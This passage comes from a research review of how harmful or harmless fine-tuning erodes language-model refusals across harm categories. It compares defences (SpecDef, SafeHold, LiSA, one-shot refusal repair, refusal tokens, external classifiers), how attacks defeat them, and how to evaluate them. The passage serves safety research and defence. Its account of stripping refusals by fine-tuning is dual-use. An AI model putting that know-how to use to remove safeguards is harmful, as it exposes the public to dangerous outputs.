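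But the attack examples came from BeaverTails, the same dataset as the defence examples. Training on HEx-PHI could break the protection, even though the two datasets cover many of the same harms. Defending against harmful question-answering also did not protect the model against training on toxic text. The protection therefore seems to depend on how closely the attack data resembles the defence data in wording and format, not just on the harm category. A BeaverTails question-answer pair can also have several harm labels, so the defence data may have included some content from the withheld categories.

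More intensive training also defeated the method, and fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken it. After the researchers fine-tuned the defended model on one harmless dataset, the same attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that fine-tuning.

Orgad and colleagues tested more cleanly whether protection spreads across harm categories. They set to zero the 0.0005% to 0.001% of weights that most helped a model to produce harmful answers. When they chose these weights using only malware requests, removing them also substantially reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. This held even after they had disabled the model's refusals, in which case the model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

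Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these answers had the form of harmful content but no usable substance. The altered models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often. Orgad and colleagues present the result as a finding about how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly training undoes such defences. They applied representation noising to Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge to 33%. In all but the gentlest of five training runs, the score rose back above 60% within about 40 steps. The test measures knowledge rather than refusals, but the results show that the defence adds little work for an attacker.

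The same paper explains what a stronger defence of this kind would have to do. For a simple, convex training objective, the best method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the lowest possible error in about

k = √(2Ld²/ε) steps

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best weights for the new task, and L measures how sharply the objective curves. A pretrained model's weights are usually close to good weights for a new task, so a defender can do little about d. The researchers' method, SpecDef, increases L instead. It rescales parts of the weights and adds layers that cancel the rescaling's effect on the model's answers. By this formula, increasing L 100-fold makes training take ten times as many steps.

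This defence slows training on any data, including harmless data, so it doesn't depend on spread between categories. It could prevent accidental damage, but the researchers prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training, though this increases the model's size linearly. The proof applies to a broad class of similar defences.

Developers can also choose safety examples whose effects are more likely to survive later training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-2-7B on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data they later used for fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions raised harmfulness to 44.7% in the version trained on similar examples and 39.7% in the version trained on dissimilar ones. When the researchers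 also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca training, the figures were 27.7% and 17.3%, the largest gap they report between the two versions.

This fits the simple model of refusal, in which training on one request affects another less when the two have little in common. But dissimilar safety examples did not consistently protect against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples unless the researchers added another defence. The amount of safety data also mattered more than its similarity. Training on all 7,700 or so safety examples kept harmfulness after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 32.3%, lower than training on either set of 5,000. And a developer who releases a model publicly rarely knows what data other people will train it on.

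### During fine-tuning

A company that runs a fine-tuning service controls the training, so it has more options. The simplest is to screen customers' data for the gravest harms, such as weapons and malware, but this misses data from other categories that can weaken the same refusals. The fake news request that weakened refusals in nearly every category would pass a screen for weapons, and general harmful examples damaged refusals of malicious coding requests more than harmful coding examples did. Even a screen for every kind of harm would miss the harmless data that weakens refusals. If customers can train with rewards, the company also has to check what they reward, because they may pair a mild request with a reward for harmful compliance.

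Tian and colleagues conclude that a provider can't tell from the submitted data which refusals need protection, so it has to supply its own safety examples. Their defence, SafeHold, uses eight harmful requests, picked at random from the first 30 in AdvBench, and pairs them all with the same two-sentence refusal. The eight requests stay the same whatever the customer submits. At each step, the provider minimises

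total loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × anchoring loss + 1.0 × refusal loss

The anchoring loss covers the first word fragment of the model's answer to each of the eight requests. It measures how far the current probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities q, using the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible fragments. The refusal loss is the average of −log p over every fragment in the refusal, so it trains the model to complete the refusal as well as start it.

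The researchers tested SafeHold on five open models, which they fine-tuned on 300 general harmful examples. The table gives averages over the models. Of the five rival defences, LiSA was the best at preventing harmful answers. It alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples.

| Training | Harmful coding requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Programming tasks solved |
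|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52% | 4% | 42% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95% | 59% | 38% |
| Harmful data with LiSA | 47% | 11% | 35% |
| Harmful data with SafeHold | 23% | 3% | 48% |

With SafeHold, the models answered fewer harmful coding requests than before any fine-tuning, without refusing more harmless ones. They answered 72% of the harmful requests with the anchoring loss alone and 43% with the refusal loss alone. Protecting the whole refusal was important, since the models still answered 62% when anchoring was combined with training on just the first fragment of the refusal. This fits the earlier finding that a fine-tuned model may begin to refuse and then give harmful content anyway.

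The exact figures may overstate how well the method works, because the weight on the refusal loss was the one that gave the best average result for all five models in the tests themselves. Halving the weight raised harmful answers by DeepSeek-Coder from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised them to 59%. It is also unclear why models trained on harmful data and refusals would get better at programming, as Llama-3.1-8B did when the share of tasks it solved rose from 37% to 50%.

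SafeHold relies on refusals spreading from eight requests to the many others a customer might unlock. The tests show this only for coding requests, and some of the eight may have concerned hacking or malware, since they came from AdvBench, which mixes many harms. Tian and colleagues also did not test whether a provider could protect most refusals while letting a customer loosen one category. If a clinic wanted a model to give more medical advice, SafeHold might restore the refusals the clinic was trying to remove.

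If providers add their own refusals to the fine-tuning data, drawing them from many harm categories helps. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 everyday instructions, adding safety examples in some runs. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 spread evenly across harm categories.

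Random examples brought most of the improvement, although they too came from a varied collection. Choosing examples for even coverage, without favouring refusals, gave 1.32, so both coverage and refusals seemed to help. With 1,000 examples, the difference between random and carefully chosen ones was too small to be meaningful. Large numbers of safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests. These results suggest that broad coverage makes a small set of refusals more efficient, but most of the protection doesn't require an example for every harm.

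### Repair after fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that improving safety in one category can improve it in others comes from repairing a model with a single refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues (*Safety at One Shot*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which it gave harmful answers to 95.2% of test requests. They then trained it on one harmful request paired with a refusal, and repeated the experiment with requests from different categories.

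| Category of the one refusal | Harmful answers after repair |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Zhang and colleagues give only overall rates, but these show that the repair spread to other categories. The percentages are consistent with HEx-PHI's 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. If a malware refusal had restored only malware refusals, at least 86% of the requests would still have received harmful answers. The actual rate was 16.4%, or 54 requests. Those 54 could be scattered across the categories or make up nearly all of two categories that the repair missed.

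Three refusals that the researchers call general worked best, leaving harmful answers at 0.0% to 0.3%. One of them is about getting past system security checks, which doesn't seem more general than a refusal about illegal activity. The table has one example per category, so the differences could come from that example's wording as much as from its subject.

The repair worked less completely on other models. After similar damage, one refusal cut the rate of harmful answers from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both rates were below the models' original levels of 23.6% and 12.1%. The researchers also tested general knowledge, conversation and the skills that fine-tuning had taught, and found little change. Those tests may miss new refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

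Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to different refusals changing a model's weights in similar directions. They compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from a larger set. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models, where 1 means complete overlap. The simple model predicts this if refusals share a core, but refusals also use similar words, which would make their gradients alike even without a shared core.

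Zhang and colleagues emphasise how little work the repair takes. But if one example can restore refusals, the repaired refusals may be as easy to lose as the original ones. The method suits a provider that can repair a model and then keep control of it, but it doesn't stop someone with the weights from training the refusals away again.

### Testing after fine-tuning

Since the damage can reach any category, a developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose has to test its refusals in all of them. One training run also isn't enough to judge a defence. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, with five runs for each combination of model and dataset. Those five runs differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.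 In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench requests after one run and 82% after another.

That is a difference of about 40 requests out of 440, even though the data and settings were the same. A defence that appears to lower harmful answers by nine percentage points in a single run may therefore have had no effect. Repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model also gave different results, because models generate text partly at random.

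Testing a single category takes far more requests than most benchmarks provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 200 requests in that category before fine-tuning and another 200 after. Covering SORRY-Bench's 44 categories this thoroughly would take 8,800 requests for each round of testing. Using the same requests in both rounds would reduce the number somewhat. A smaller test can still detect a collapse in refusals but can easily miss moderate damage in one category.

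Safety scores also need to be read alongside capability scores. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it answers harmful requests with incoherent text, which automated judges don't score reliably. In Tian and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, the model with LiSA gave harmful answers to only 35% of one set of cybersecurity requests, compared with 95% without a defence. But it also solved none of 164 programming tasks and tended to repeat the same few words. Incoherent output was counted as a failed attack, so some of LiSA's apparent safety may be due to damage to the model.

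### Separate controls inside the model

Some researchers try to make refusals separately adjustable, so that loosening one category doesn't require training against refusals at all. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models that learn to begin each refusal with a special marker for the type of request. When a request arrives, the system finds the most probable refusal marker, c. The model refuses if

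c is in the operator's chosen set, and p(c) > T

where T is a threshold. An operator can make one type of refusal rarer by raising its threshold, or suppress its marker altogether, without changing the weights. In the tests, suppressing the marker for one type gave the researchers control over refusals of that type.

The tests used five types of refusal from the CoCoNot dataset, which sorts requests mainly by the reason for declining them, such as missing information or danger. Separating these types is easier than separating fraud from malware, because refusals for different reasons are much more distinct inside a model than refusals of different harms. Fine-tuning against one marker could also weaken the others, because the markers come at the start of the answer, where harmful training changes a model's predictions most.

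Conditional steering, a related approach, steers the model towards refusal only when a detector finds signs of a particular harm category in the model's activations. Such detectors seem feasible, since Howard and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ten harm categories apart. But the steering itself may be hard to confine to one category, because the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues tested had much the same effects when strengthened. Keeping the categories separate would then depend almost entirely on the detector, and any request it misclassified would be steered when it shouldn't be, or not steered when it should.

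Training might create refusal directions that are easier to separate. Khindkar and Povarova cite 2026 work in which researchers fine-tuned models with category markers, obtained separable directions for the categories, and used them to control several kinds of refusal. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results, since the models they studied had not learned to label their refusals. It also suggests that refusals share a mechanism partly because of how developers train models, and that developers could make refusals more separate.

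### Safeguards outside the model

A provider can instead leave the model unchanged and add classifiers that check requests and answers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5, the version for general use, passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying its abilities into other models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. Anthropic initially gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and said it intended to expand access soon.

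A provider can avoid cross-category spread by offering customers the same model with different external safeguards, because the weights don't change. If it switches off the cybersecurity classifier for a security company, the model still refuses fraud and self-harm requests as before. The provider can also reverse the change or limit it to one customer. But relaxing an external safeguard only helps if the model itself will answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused most advanced security requests even without its external safeguards.

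Outer safeguards also make mistakes. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes flagged harmless requests. Such errors are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 9% of the requests it flags will be dangerous. Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a weaker model, which inconveniences users less than a refusal would, because most of these requests still get an answer.

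Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers that its developer recommends, leaving only the protections in the weights. A company that hosts a model can keep its classifiers running when customers fine-tune the model, so they may still catch harmful answers after the model's own refusals have weakened.

### Reach and containment

Safety training can't include every harmful request that people will think of. If refusals share a core, a model that learns to refuse fraud and violence will also tend to refuse kinds of harm its developers never considered. In the simple model of refusal, learning to refuse one category raises another's refusal score in the same proportion as unlearning it lowers that score. Making refusals more general therefore helps them cover new harms, but it also means that weakening one category weakens the others more.

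If a model's refusals in each harm category were fully separate, the fake news request would have done little damage beyond fake news, and a clinic could loosen medical refusals without much risk to the rest. But one refusal about illegal activity could not have repaired almost all of Llama-2's refusals. Each category would need its own safety examples and repairs, and the model might not refuse harmful requests that fitted none of the categories.

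Providers that keep control of their models can train broad refusals into the model and add separate safeguards around it for the most serious harm categories, so that a failure of the shared refusal mechanism doesn't expose every category at once. Developers of open models don't have that option. For them, broader refusals come with a greater risk that training in one category will remove refusals in the others.
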